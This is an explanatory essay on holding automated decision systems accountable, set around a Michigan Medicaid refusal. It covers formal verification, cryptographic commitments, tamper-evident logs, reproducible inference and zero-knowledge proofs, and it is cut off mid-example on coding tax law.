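# Accountability for automated decisions and the use of formal verification as evidence

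## What accountability asks and what a formal proof is

An automated decision system turns information about a person or situation into a decision. It consists of program code, any model that has learned its rules from data, the databases they draw on, and the settings that staff choose. Public agencies use such systems to grant or refuse benefits, lenders use them to score borrowers, and carmakers use them to steer cars. Accountability for these decisions means that a person or organisation must explain and justify them to a body that can ask questions and impose consequences. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, can supply part of the evidence. It uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does on every input in a stated range, whereas testing shows only what the program did on the inputs tried.

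### A refusal in Michigan

In August 2025 Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare inflammatory disease, applied for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Michigan refused her in September, in a notice that gave incorrect income information and classed her as not disabled. She appealed, and the state did not approve her until January 2026. In the meantime she paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines and cut back on doctor's visits. KFF Health News reported her case in a July 2026 investigation, *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*.

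Noon qualified through a scheme for disabled people who work. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan freedom to work for individuals with disabilities law*, applicants must be disabled, aged 16 to 64, and have a countable income of at most 250% of the federal poverty level. Only part of a disabled applicant's earnings counts. Noon's attorney, Anastassia Kolosova, thinks the state's eligibility software, Bridges, failed to register the disability and therefore applied the wrong income formula, although the state already had the information it needed. This is an outsider's inference, and both the state and Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs Bridges under contract, say they know of no systemic fault. Neither would answer KFF Health News's detailed questions about the case, and Kolosova could not get a meeting with officials to find out what had gone wrong.

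The dispute is about what the system did with Noon's application, which income rule it applied, and whether that was the rule in the department's manual. It is also about whether the manual is lawful and who is responsible for the result: the department, Deloitte, or a caseworker who typed something in. An expert with the logs and the code might settle the first three questions. A court has to decide lawfulness. In 2024, a federal judge ruled in a case about Tennessee's own Deloitte-built system that the state had violated federal law and the Constitution. Deloitte was not a defendant, and it maintains that the states own these systems and direct how they operate. KFF Health News has also cited a federal audit office's finding that about 100,000 eligible people in Texas lost coverage because of eligibility system errors.

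### Accountability as a relationship

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a definition that later writers on algorithms have adopted. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The consequences can be informal, so an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone still counts, but if no consequence is possible, the actor is only providing information. Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because publishing records helps a forum but does not oblige any particular body to examine them.

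By this standard, Noon got half of what accountability requires. The appeal produced a judgement and a remedy, but nobody has publicly explained why the system refused her. Kolosova's organisation hears of perhaps two or three such refusals a month, and without an explanation outsiders cannot tell whether they share a cause.

The case also shows what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account. For automated decisions, the equivalent of the organisation is the controller, which here means whoever builds or runs the system and answers for it. This meaning is wider than the one in data protection law.

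Some technical writing treats accountability as a feature that engineers can build into software. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), call this a grammatical illusion, because an algorithm cannot answer to anyone and accountability lies in the relations between developers, regulators and the public. They add that the public also needs a way to challenge the forum that holds developers to account. In the United States this is mainly done through the courts, where plaintiffs often lack documentation of how the system works. A proof about a program can help with that shortage, but only if someone has the right to demand it and act on it.

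### Evidence before and after, and the limits of publishing code

Some evidence about a system can exist before its first decision, such as design documents, test results and proofs about the code. Other evidence appears only after the system has made decisions, such as logs or an investigator's reconstruction after a harm. *Accountable Software Systems* (Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues), the report of a 2023 seminar, reports that the computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum prefers a spectrum in time to this two-way split. Engineers mostly study the earlier kind of evidence, and legal institutions mostly work with the later kind. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes using the earlier kind to make the later kind possible. An investigator can use a log only if a programmer wrote the software to record enough detail, and someone can rewrite the log because it is an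 ordinary file.

A proof completed before launch can cover every future applicant, but it cannot show that the proved program was the one that handled Noon's file in September. A trustworthy log can show that for a single file.

People who want to hold a system to account often ask for its source code. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing code is often neither sufficient nor necessary. Most people cannot read it, and experts miss errors. Heartbleed, a serious internet security flaw, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could inspect, and commercial tools designed to find that class of error missed it. A program's behaviour also depends on things outside its code, such as the version of a shared library or the time of day. If the system learned its rule from data, the code contains the learning method but not the rule. A published rule also may not be the one an agency used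 in a given case. For instance, a lottery operator can publish flawless code and secretly rerun it until it picks the winners the operator wants.

Accountability does not always require disclosing a program, because a controller can use cryptographic techniques to prove facts about it while keeping it secret. Kroll and colleagues use these techniques mainly to show procedural regularity, meaning that the controller applied the same announced rules in every case. Secrecy can be legitimate, since publishing the formula for selecting tax audits would help people cheat on their taxes, and publishing inputs would expose applicants' private data.

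An investigator may still need the code. Kroll and colleagues consider testing much more effective when the tester can see the code, but they object to treating publication as a complete solution. The Michigan case gives their objection some limited support, because the statute was public and Noon still could not learn from it why the system had not followed it.

### Program, specification, proof

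Computer scientists call a fact about a program's behaviour an invariant if it holds for every input. The invariants a program ought to have make up its specification. For formal verification, somebody has to write the specification unambiguously in logic. A person or a tool then works from the program's text and either derives the property for every input in the range considered, which is a proof, or finds an input that breaks it, which is a counterexample.

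Kroll and colleagues argue that no overseer should believe a developer's claims about a system without strong evidence of this sort. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that regulators approved on the strength of the manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug let it deliver unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths.

A toy version of the Michigan income test shows how the method works. DB101's *How Health Benefits Work*, a guide for applicants, gives the limit as $3,260 of countable income a month (the figure moves with the poverty level). For counting earnings, the Michigan Department of Health & Human Services' *Freedom to Work (FTW)* (2024), a chapter of its eligibility manual, refers to policies related to Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit. Under that benefit's own rule, which the Social Security Administration's *Earned Income Exclusion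 (SSI eligible)* sets out, the first $65 of monthly earnings and half of the rest do not count. Leave out age, savings and other income, and three lines will do:

```
countable = earnings
if flag: countable = (earnings - 65) / 2
approve = (countable <= 3260)
```

`earnings` is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 20,000, and `flag` is true if a caseworker has ticked the disability box. A third input, `finding`, is true if the state holds a federal finding of disability, but the program never uses it. The specification requires the program to approve whenever `finding` is true and (earnings − 65) / 2 is at most 3,260, which means earnings of at most $6,585. The code is invented and surely looks nothing like Bridges, but its mistake is the kind Kolosova suspects.

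Symbolic execution is a way of running a program on unknowns instead of values. The tool leaves `earnings` and `flag` open, and wherever the program could go either way it follows both branches, writing down the condition that leads into each. The toy has four paths:

| Disability box | Earnings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ticked | at most 6,585 | approve |
| ticked | above 6,585 | refuse |
| not ticked | at most 3,260 | approve |
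| not ticked | above 3,260 | refuse |

Between them the four rows describe the program's behaviour on every possible input.

The next step uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and bits can be true and gives an example when it can. To check the specification, the tool uses the solver to search for a violation: an applicant with a finding on file and earnings of at most $6,585 whom the program refuses. If the caseworker ticked the box, refusal requires earnings above $6,585, which cannot be true of such an applicant, so that path has no violation. If the box is blank, refusal requires only earnings above $3,260, and the solver can return an example such as earnings of $4,000. The program counts all $4,000 and refuses the applicant, although the correct countable income is $1,967.50, well under the limit.

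If line 2 is repaired to test `finding` instead of `flag`, the solver reports that no violation exists on any path, which is a proof for every input in the range. The repaired program still violates the statute, because it approves a person with no disability who earns $3,000 a month. The proof is valid, but the specification covered only wrongful refusals. Kroll and colleagues make the general point that a proof shows that software matches its specification, but not whether the specification is detailed enough, lawful or good policy.

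### What 3,000 clean tests are worth

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 applications at random from those actually submitted, runs them through a program, and sees no failures. If the program fails on a share *p* of such applications, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So the tester can say, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That bound is useful, but a state that decides a million applications a year could stay within it and still wrongly refuse nearly a thousand people.

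Random testing is most likely to miss errors that affect rare groups. Suppose one applicant in 5,000 has a finding on file, a blank box and earnings between the two thresholds. The original toy program refuses all of them, but 3,000 random tests would include none of them about 55% of the time. A figure from random testing also applies only to the population the tester sampled, so it no longer holds if a new law changes who applies.

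A proof holds no matter who applies. In the toy example, it covers all 80,004 combinations of inputs, though a computer could also try these one by one. If the program took ten dollar amounts instead of one, there would be more than 10⁴³ combinations, too many to try, but a solver might still finish quickly because it handles whole ranges of values at once. Testers can also cover a whole class of inputs with one test if analysis of the code shows that the program treats them identically.

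Kroll and colleagues say that a proof makes testing for the proved invariants unnecessary. This is true only to the extent that the program in the proof matches the system in operation. A test on the live system uses the actual database and libraries, and could catch a fault in them that a proof about three lines of code does not cover.

### What no tool can decide

Automatic checking has a limit. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever finish. If a program H could do this, we could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would finish when given its own text. The second program then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs yes and stopping if H outputs no. Given its own text, the second program would finish exactly if it did not finish,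 which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

In 1953 H. G. Rice extended the result to every nontrivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. For example, an eligibility program could be written to run any program P first and then refuse everyone. It would refuse eligible people exactly when P finishes, so a tool that could always tell whether a program wrongly refuses people would also solve Turing's problem.

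Both theorems rule out a single method that works on all programs, but many individual programs can still be verified. The toy program has no loops, only four paths and very simple arithmetic, so a solver always reaches an answer. Loops are harder because they can create infinitely many paths. To handle a loop, a person (or sometimes a tool) finds an invariant that holds before the loop starts and still holds after each pass, and the tool then needs to check only one pass. People have verified large programs this way, including seL4, an operating system kernel that Kroll and colleagues cite.

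A sound tool never declares a false property proved, but on some programs it will inevitably return "unknown" or run out of time. An investigator should treat that result as evidence of neither fault nor compliance. Kroll and colleagues conclude that observers can never be certain of a property unless designers built the system to guarantee it. That is too strong for short code without loops, because a solver can determine whether the property holds regardless of who wrote the code. For large systems, designing for verification is good advice, because splitting code into modules with simple invariants leaves far fewer places where a tool can fail to reach an answer.

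## Building a system whose decisions can be checked later

Designing for verification also means deciding before launch what evidence the system will keep. In the toy income test, an investigator would want to know which version of the three lines ran and whether the disability box was ticked at the time. If the software overwrites the box whenever a caseworker corrects it, the investigator can't recover the old value.

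Procedural regularity, the property that Kroll and colleagues want controllers to be able to show, has four conditions:

1. The controller used the same rule for every decision.
2. The controller fixed the whole rule, and recorded it reliably, before knowing whom it would decide about.
3. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
4. If a decision needs random inputs, no interested party controls them.

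Fixing the rule early makes it harder to target a particular person. Otherwise, a tax authority could give extra weight to one combination of postal code, gender and birth month, which is often enough to single somebody out. An official can still target someone by guessing what their tax return will look like. Reproducibility matters most in practice, because nobody can check that the controller used the same rule throughout unless they can rerun the decisions.

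### A lottery nobody could rerun

Kroll and colleagues apply the conditions to the US diversity visa lottery, which grants 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The State Department's software puts applicants from each country in random order, and a formula determines how many from the top of each list go on to screening. In the 2012 lottery, the department announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants suspect that the government picks its favourites, and winners can face reprisals from people who see a visa as proof of collaboration with the United States.

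Publishing the code and data would not show that the winners were chosen fairly. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run produces different winners, and the department cannot show that the run it announced was the only one. Suppose an official's favourite has a 1% chance in each run. After 300 secret runs, the chance of at least one win is about 95%, and the winning run looks the same as an honest one. Applicants also do not want their names published. Replacing the names with record numbers would hide them, but officials could then assign the winning numbers to their friends afterwards.

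In a workable ordering of the redesign, the department publishes commitments to its source code and to a random value of its own well before applications open. When applications close, it publishes a commitment to all the applications. A public ceremony then produces a second random value. The software combines the two values and orders the applicants, and the department announces the winners and a cryptographic proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, selects exactly these people. An auditor can later open the commitments and check that the code follows the statute.

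### Commitments

A commitment works like a sealed envelope left with a third party. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string (256 bits for the common SHA-256). Changing one character of the file yields an unrelated string. The controller picks a long random value *r*, joins it to the policy file, and publishes the hash, *c* = H(*r*, policy), somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the Federal Register. It keeps the file and *r* secret. To open the commitment, it hands over both, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*.

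The commitment is binding because a controller that wanted to swap the policy would need another file and random value with the same hash. Nobody knows a feasible way to find such a pair, and trial and error would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. The commitment is also hiding because *c* reveals nothing useful about the file. Hiding depends on the random value *r*, because if a state hashed the toy applicant's earnings alone, anyone could hash all 20,001 possible dollar amounts and find the match.

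A controller can still cheat by publishing a meaningless string or by losing *r* when it is convenient. Observers can then tell that something is wrong, but they can't tell what it is. Kroll and colleagues compare this to destroyed evidence. Under US federal procedure, if a party failed to preserve electronic records in order to deprive its opponent of them, a court may presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party. A controller could also commit to two policies and later open whichever one suits it, so a regulator or statute has to determine which commitment counts. The controller need not open its commitment publicly, which matters where it claims a trade secret.

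### Random choices that nobody can steer

To make a lottery repeatable, a programmer replaces all its random choices with a single recorded value, the seed. A standard algorithm turns the seed into as many random-looking numbers as the program needs. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so whoever chooses the seed also determines who wins.

The remedy is to mix values from parties who do not trust one another. In the visa lottery, each applicant's place could depend on H(*a*, *b*, *id*), where *a* is the department's committed value, *b* comes from the public ceremony, and *id* is a short code derived from the application. The department cannot change *a* after seeing *b*, and anyone who rigs the ceremony cannot steer the result without knowing *a*.

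Mixing sources of randomness is worthwhile because single sources have failed. An employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association went to prison for installing software on the computer that drew the "Hot Lotto" numbers and using what it revealed to buy winning tickets. The 1969 US military draft lottery, which drew birthdays physically, favoured some months over others even though there was no known tampering. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes fresh random data every few minutes, but some people distrust it because the institute once standardised a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely placed a back door.

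Two loopholes remain even with a good seed. If the controller can choose the order of cases, it can compute the upcoming random numbers and match them to the people it prefers, so it must commit to the order as well. A department that still holds *a* after the ceremony can also work out the winners before anyone else, then report a technical fault and start again. The rules must therefore specify in advance what happens if the department never reveals *a*.

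### A record that an investigator can replay

An eligibility system such as Bridges needs a record of each decision because it makes decisions every day on data that keep changing, whereas a lottery runs once a year on a closed list.

| What to keep | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Version of the code, libraries and model | A repair made in October says nothing about a refusal in September |
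| Inputs as the system received them | The database may since have changed, and the system may have misread it |
| Settings | Limits such as the $3,260 income test move from year to year |
| Seed | Without it, nobody can repeat a random choice |
| Output | The investigator compares it with the rerun and with the letter the applicant received |
| Human changes | A caseworker may have typed in a value or overridden the result |

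In the toy case, the recorded inputs would settle the question quickly because they would show a blank disability box beside a federal finding of disability, which today's database alone could not show.

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a common format for such records, meant for AI agents in regulated fields, where the law often requires decisions to be documented without specifying how. Each entry holds a claim, its source, who made the claim and when, how to check it, and a hash of the source as it stood on retrieval. If a guideline has changed since the agent cited it, the hash no longer matches and the checker must reject the claim.

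A hash chain makes any change to a log's existing entries detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the controller publishes the latest hash at regular intervals, such as daily. Editing an old entry changes every hash from that point on, so they no longer match the published ones.

Checking one entry against a chain means working through all the later ones. A Merkle tree is faster. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains to be published. Twenty hashes are then enough to show that a particular entry belongs to a batch of a million. A benefits agency could print those twenty hashes on the decision letter as a receipt.

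Neither structure prevents the controller from logging a false entry, and the controller can still alter anything it has logged since it last published a root. It could also leave out a decision, although an applicant with a refusal letter and no valid receipt would have evidence of the omission. Everyone has to see the same published root, or the controller could keep one log for the regulator and another for applicants.

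### Models that give a different answer the second time

The toy program is easy to replay because it does simple arithmetic on a few numbers. Learned models usually use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A lender that approves risk scores of at most 0.6 would approve the applicant only if the additions were done in the second order.

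The problem is worst in large language models. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, the size of the batch depends on traffic, and the graphics processor may add numbers in a different order for each size. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason a model that always picks the most likely next word can still give different replies to the same prompt. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affects the result, and obtained 1,000 identical runs from an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. *LLM-42* (2026) rejects that approach as overly restrictive. Its system generates text the fast way and, only for requests that need reproducibility, checks the text against a reproducible computation and rolls back where the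 two differ.

Recording the seed does not help with any of this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draws by which a model picks its words, but reproducible arithmetic requires separate measures. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found the same batch effect in image generators, and its authors know of no tested fix.

The record for a learned model therefore has to be longer. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), reruns matched bit for bit once the researchers fixed the hardware type, the software versions, the number format of the weights and how they split the model across chips. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the output. *Vosti* (2026) adds the server's scheduler and its memory of earlier text to the list, since these determine what the arithmetic routines receive.

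A controller that rents a model from a provider may have none of this information, and the provider can update the model without notice. For such cases, Kadaboina proposes a weaker record that logs the inputs, the output, the model's identifier and the time, so that an auditor can run the request again and see how far the new answer differs. Kadaboina concedes that whether this would satisfy any particular regulation is an open legal question. The record is also weaker evidence, because unless it specifies the conditions of the original run, a mismatch on replay does not show tampering, and the controller can blame almost any discrepancy on rounding.

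Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem because its results do not depend on the order of additions. The change is easy for a small credit model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) makes it for language models with around 30 billion parameters, with some loss of fidelity. On a standard collection of text, the whole-number version chose the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two of the models scored within two points of their originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A controller that wants exact replay has to serve the whole-number version to its users, because a record from one version is not evidence of what the other did.

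### Proving compliance without opening the envelope

Opening a commitment discloses the rule or somebody's private data. A zero-knowledge proof lets the controller prove how it reached a decision without opening the commitments. The controller publishes three commitments: *A* to the rule, *B* to the inputs in one case, and *C* to the outcome. It then proves that applying the rule in *A* to the inputs in *B* gives the outcome in *C*. The verifier learns nothing else about the contents. If *A* is the same in every case, the verifier also learns that the controller used one rule for everyone.

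In outline, the prover rewrites the program as a long list of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for steps that don't fit that form. It encodes all the intermediate values of the run in a polynomial, commits to it, and must then give the polynomial's value at points chosen at random. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is about a million (2²⁰) and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a false run passes a check with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁸. Extra random values in the encoding keep the answers from revealing the data. In practice, the prover derives the points from a hash of its earlier messages, whose output it cannot usefully control. The finished proof is therefore a file that anyone can check months later.

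These systems calculate modulo a prime number, so results wrap around as on a clock. For example, 60 plus 50 is 9 modulo 101. A careless design would let a dishonest prover present 9 as the ordinary sum of 60 and 50. Solberg's system works modulo a prime of about two billion, and much of its design consists of limits that keep every value too small to wrap.

If Michigan ran the toy program under this scheme, outsiders could confirm, without seeing anyone's earnings, that the state had applied one rule to every applicant. An applicant with a federal finding and earnings of $4,000 could receive the opening of her own *B* and see that the state had processed her application with a blank box.

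A zero-knowledge proof of this kind covers only a single run, so it combines well with formal verification. A controller can verify a program once and then prove in each case that it ran that program. The controller can also build a check into the run. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, the software computes an applicant's credit score, computes it again with the applicant's gender reversed, and proves that the two scores match, though only for that applicant.

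*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, an auditing framework built around such proofs. In its example, a bank wants to keep its credit-scoring model secret but has to show an auditor that its scores come from an approved model. The bank commits to the model's weights, lookup tables and compiled form, and the auditor also holds the Merkle root of a set of approved inputs. A valid proof establishes that the committed model produced a given score from an approved input. If the bank changes the model, even just to recalibrate it, the commitment no longer matches and the bank has to make a new one.

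The proof does not show that the bank uses the same model on its customers. The bank could submit valid proofs about the approved model and then run a different one. Kroll and colleagues note a similar but less sinister substitution in voting, where many US jurisdictions have run updated, uncertified software in place of the certified version. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest hardware that attests to what it is running, signed logs of which model was loaded, or a hash chain over every input and output served. If each customer's letter included the commitments for that decision, the bank would have to produce a matching proof for the score the customer received, which it could not do if it had used a different model.

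### What the proofs cost

Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token from a 7-billion-parameter model. The table below compares figures for the small models that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested with later figures for language models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed DeepProve, a prover presented by Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues in *DeepProve* (2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024. The largest model in the table is the one used with FlashProve, which Anthropic announced in November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

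| Model | Parameters | Proof covers | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 110 | one prediction | 0.4 to 0.6 s | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| Small neural network, credit data | 7,800 | one prediction | 0.7 s | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| MobileNet-v2, image classifier | 0.4 to 3.5 million | one image | 7.8 s | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 16 tokens | 526 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
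| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | one run | 388 s | *Towards Verifiable AI* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,024-token requests | about 110 tokens a second | Pogorelec |

The hardware ranges from a desktop workstation to a data-centre graphics processor, so comparisons between rows are rough. The time for MobileNet-v2 stays at 7.8 seconds even though the largest version does about 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. This is because the proving tool padded all the versions to the same size, and the time depends on the padded size. *NanoZK* (2026) reports a similar plateau for the same reason. The time will jump once a model exceeds the padded size.

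Proving a decision already takes little time for models of the size that lenders and agencies often use. At 0.6 seconds each, one workstation could prove a million decisions in about a week. That figure is for a logistic regression with 110 parameters, however, and a real eligibility system has far more rules and reads from many databases. The proof for the logistic regression takes about 100,000 times as long as the computation itself, but the computation takes only five millionths of a second. The ratio is much lower for language models. Solberg reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the model's own run and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, and Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times.

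The two recent systems prove different things, so anyone who receives a proof has to check what it proves. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words and where the model stopped. It is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak the model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg, its default proof checks only one token, it does not check the random choice of words, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a complete one.

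A controller doesn't have to prove every decision. If it committed to the rule, inputs and outcome when it made the decision, it can generate the proof months later, when someone complains. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full zero-knowledge proofs best suited to this kind of audit on demand. Even if the proof for a disputed Medicaid refusal took ten minutes to compute, that would be negligible compared with the four months Noon waited.

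For a continuous stream of decisions, some methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. Proving a random tenth of the logistic regression's decisions reduced the average time to about 59 milliseconds per decision. A hash chain made later changes to the rest detectable, but a wrongful refusal outside the sample has no proof. Trusted hardware, a processor that isolates a program and signs a statement of what it ran, adds between 5% and 113% to the computing time in the studies that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite. Its evidence is unreliable if the chip has a flaw. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a spot check in which the server commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the network. This check exposes some of the model's weights to the client and covers only part of the computation.

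Proofs about learned models usually concern a rounded version of the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error from rounding at up to one part in a thousand. An error that size can reverse the decision for an applicant very close to the cut-off. Either the auditor has to check that the error is small enough for the purpose, or the controller has to use the rounded version for its real decisions.

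### True inputs and just rules

None of these methods checks whether the inputs are accurate. If a caseworker leaves the disability box blank, the state can still commit to the blank box, log it and correctly prove that the rule leads to a refusal. In the visa lottery, a corrupt official could similarly add applications from people who do not exist and give any winning places to friends, and the proof would still be valid. Kroll and colleagues point to research on secure voting for ways to show that nobody has added entries, and describe the problem as technically difficult. An employer could sign the payroll data it sends to a benefits agency, which would rule out alteration in transit but not false figures from the employer.

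The rule itself may also be wrong. The toy program meets all four conditions of procedural regularity: the same three lines apply to everyone, the programmer wrote them before any applicant appeared, anyone can rerun them, and they use no random numbers. Yet it refuses eligible people whose box is blank. Regularity does make such errors easier to trace from one person to another. If a controller has committed itself to a single rule, one mistaken refusal is evidence about everyone whose application took the same path. Kolosova could then find out whether the refusals she hears of are connected.

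## Turning a legal complaint into a formal question

Kolosova suspects that Michigan applied the wrong income formula to a disabled applicant. A solver cannot check a suspicion in that form. Someone first has to turn it into a specification, which requires a legal duty, the variables that the system sees, the condition that triggers the duty, and the result that the duty forbids. For the toy income test, these are:

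| Part of the specification | Toy income test |
|---|---|
| Duty | Approve disabled workers whose countable income is within the limit |
| Variables | `earnings`, `flag`, `finding` |
| Condition | `finding` is true and (earnings − 65) / 2 is at most 3,260 |
| Forbidden result | `approve` is false |

The variables need the most care, because the law is about people and the program has only data. The Michigan statute covers people who are disabled. The toy system holds a caseworker's tick and a federal finding, and either can be wrong. The toy program fails the specification above, but it would pass if the investigator wrote the condition with `flag`, because it approves everyone who has a ticked box and a low enough income. An agency that wrote its own specification could use `flag` and truthfully announce that it had a proof. (A complaint of discrimination also requires a choice between measures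 of fairness, which can conflict.)

The investigator also has to find the duty as it stood on the day of the decision. South Korea changed its test for small and medium-sized firms in 2015, but a clause at the end of the amending decree let firms that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) compared a coded version of the law with the status that listed companies had disclosed in their annual reports. Adding that clause, which a programmer who read only the main text would have missed, raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

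### A valid proof of an unlawful debt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. Unless the person supplied payslips or similar evidence, the scheme spread that total evenly over the fortnights.

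Suppose a person can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that (the figures are invented). A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives the benefit for 13 fortnights with no earnings. Her total for the year is $13,000, so averaging assigns $500 to every fortnight. On that basis, her benefit should have been (500 − 150) / 2 = $175 lower each fortnight, and she is asked to repay 13 × 175 = $2,275. She actually owes nothing, because she had no earnings while she was on the benefit.

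A programmer could give a valid proof that the code follows the averaging rule for every possible annual total, but the resulting debt would still be unlawful. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt calculated by averaging had no valid basis.

A specification drawn from the statute would require each fortnight's reduction to depend on that fortnight's earnings. A solver would find a counterexample at once. We can also prove that no program with the same inputs could meet this specification. A man who earns $500 in every fortnight of the year, and receives the full benefit for the last 13 fortnights without declaring his earnings, also has an annual total of $13,000, but he really does owe $2,275. The system has the same data on him as on her, so no program using that data can be right about both. Changing one line repaired the Michigan toy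 program because the federal finding was already among its inputs, but the averaging scheme could not have been repaired without collecting fortnightly earnings.

### Thresholds and judgements

Thresholds, deadlines and formulas translate well into logic, but standards such as "reasonable" or "undue hardship" do not, because they give a solver nothing to calculate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Louis Kaplow on the trade-off: rules take more effort to write, because lawmakers have to settle their content in advance, while standards take more effort to apply, because somebody has to settle it later. An engineer who replaces a standard with a number is therefore making a decision that lawmakers deliberately left to officials and courts.

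Vague words still have clear cases. *Metis AI* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished a core of settled meaning from a "penumbra of doubt" around it. An investigator can sometimes formalise part of the core without defining the whole word. If everyone agrees that a repayment plan causes undue hardship when it leaves a family no money for food, a solver can search for cases in which the program imposes such a plan.

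Standards also appear in rules that look purely numerical. In 2020, CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, had an ordinary income limit of $1,354 a month for a single person. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reproduces the hearing record of a part-time Target worker whose benefits San Diego County stopped. He had $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. The hearing decision upheld the county. But counties may count only income that is "reasonably anticipated", which means reasonably certain to arrive. If the unemployment benefit had been uncertain when the county calculated his income, it would not have counted, and he would have been far below the limit.

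An engineer can handle this by making the judgement an input. A person decides whether the income is reasonably certain, the system records who decided and why, and a proof covers the arithmetic that follows. This fits the view of Australian commentators, reported in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), that a provision requiring judgement needs a human decision-maker. Software can also check the form of a judgement. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests verifying that a constitutional balancing test discusses every affected right, which would catch an omitted right but not a bad argument.

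A formal rule that leaves out legal judgement can give many wrong answers. German hospitals may perform certain procedures only if they expect to reach a minimum number a year, and insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". In four years of decisions that Bae examined, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that were still entitled to continue rose from 34% to 64%. A program that applied only the threshold would have refused all of these entitled sites.

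### Writing law as a program

Even purely numerical law is awkward to program, because statutes tend to give a general rule first and scatter the exceptions over later paragraphs. For example, Section 121 of the US tax code exempts the profit from selling one's home. A later paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000, another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and a third removes the exemption from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years.

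*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed around this pattern. A programmer writes the general rule and each exception separately, next to the legal paragraph it comes from. The program uses the general rule if no exception applies, and the exception if exactly one does. If two apply and the law gives neither priority, the program stops and reports a conflict.

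Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, give a simplified example. Income tax is 20%, but households earning at most $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. The example leaves open what a household in both groups pays. In an ordinary programming language, someone might write:

```
if income <= 10000: rate = 0.10
elif children >= 3: rate = 0.15
else: rate = 0.20
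```

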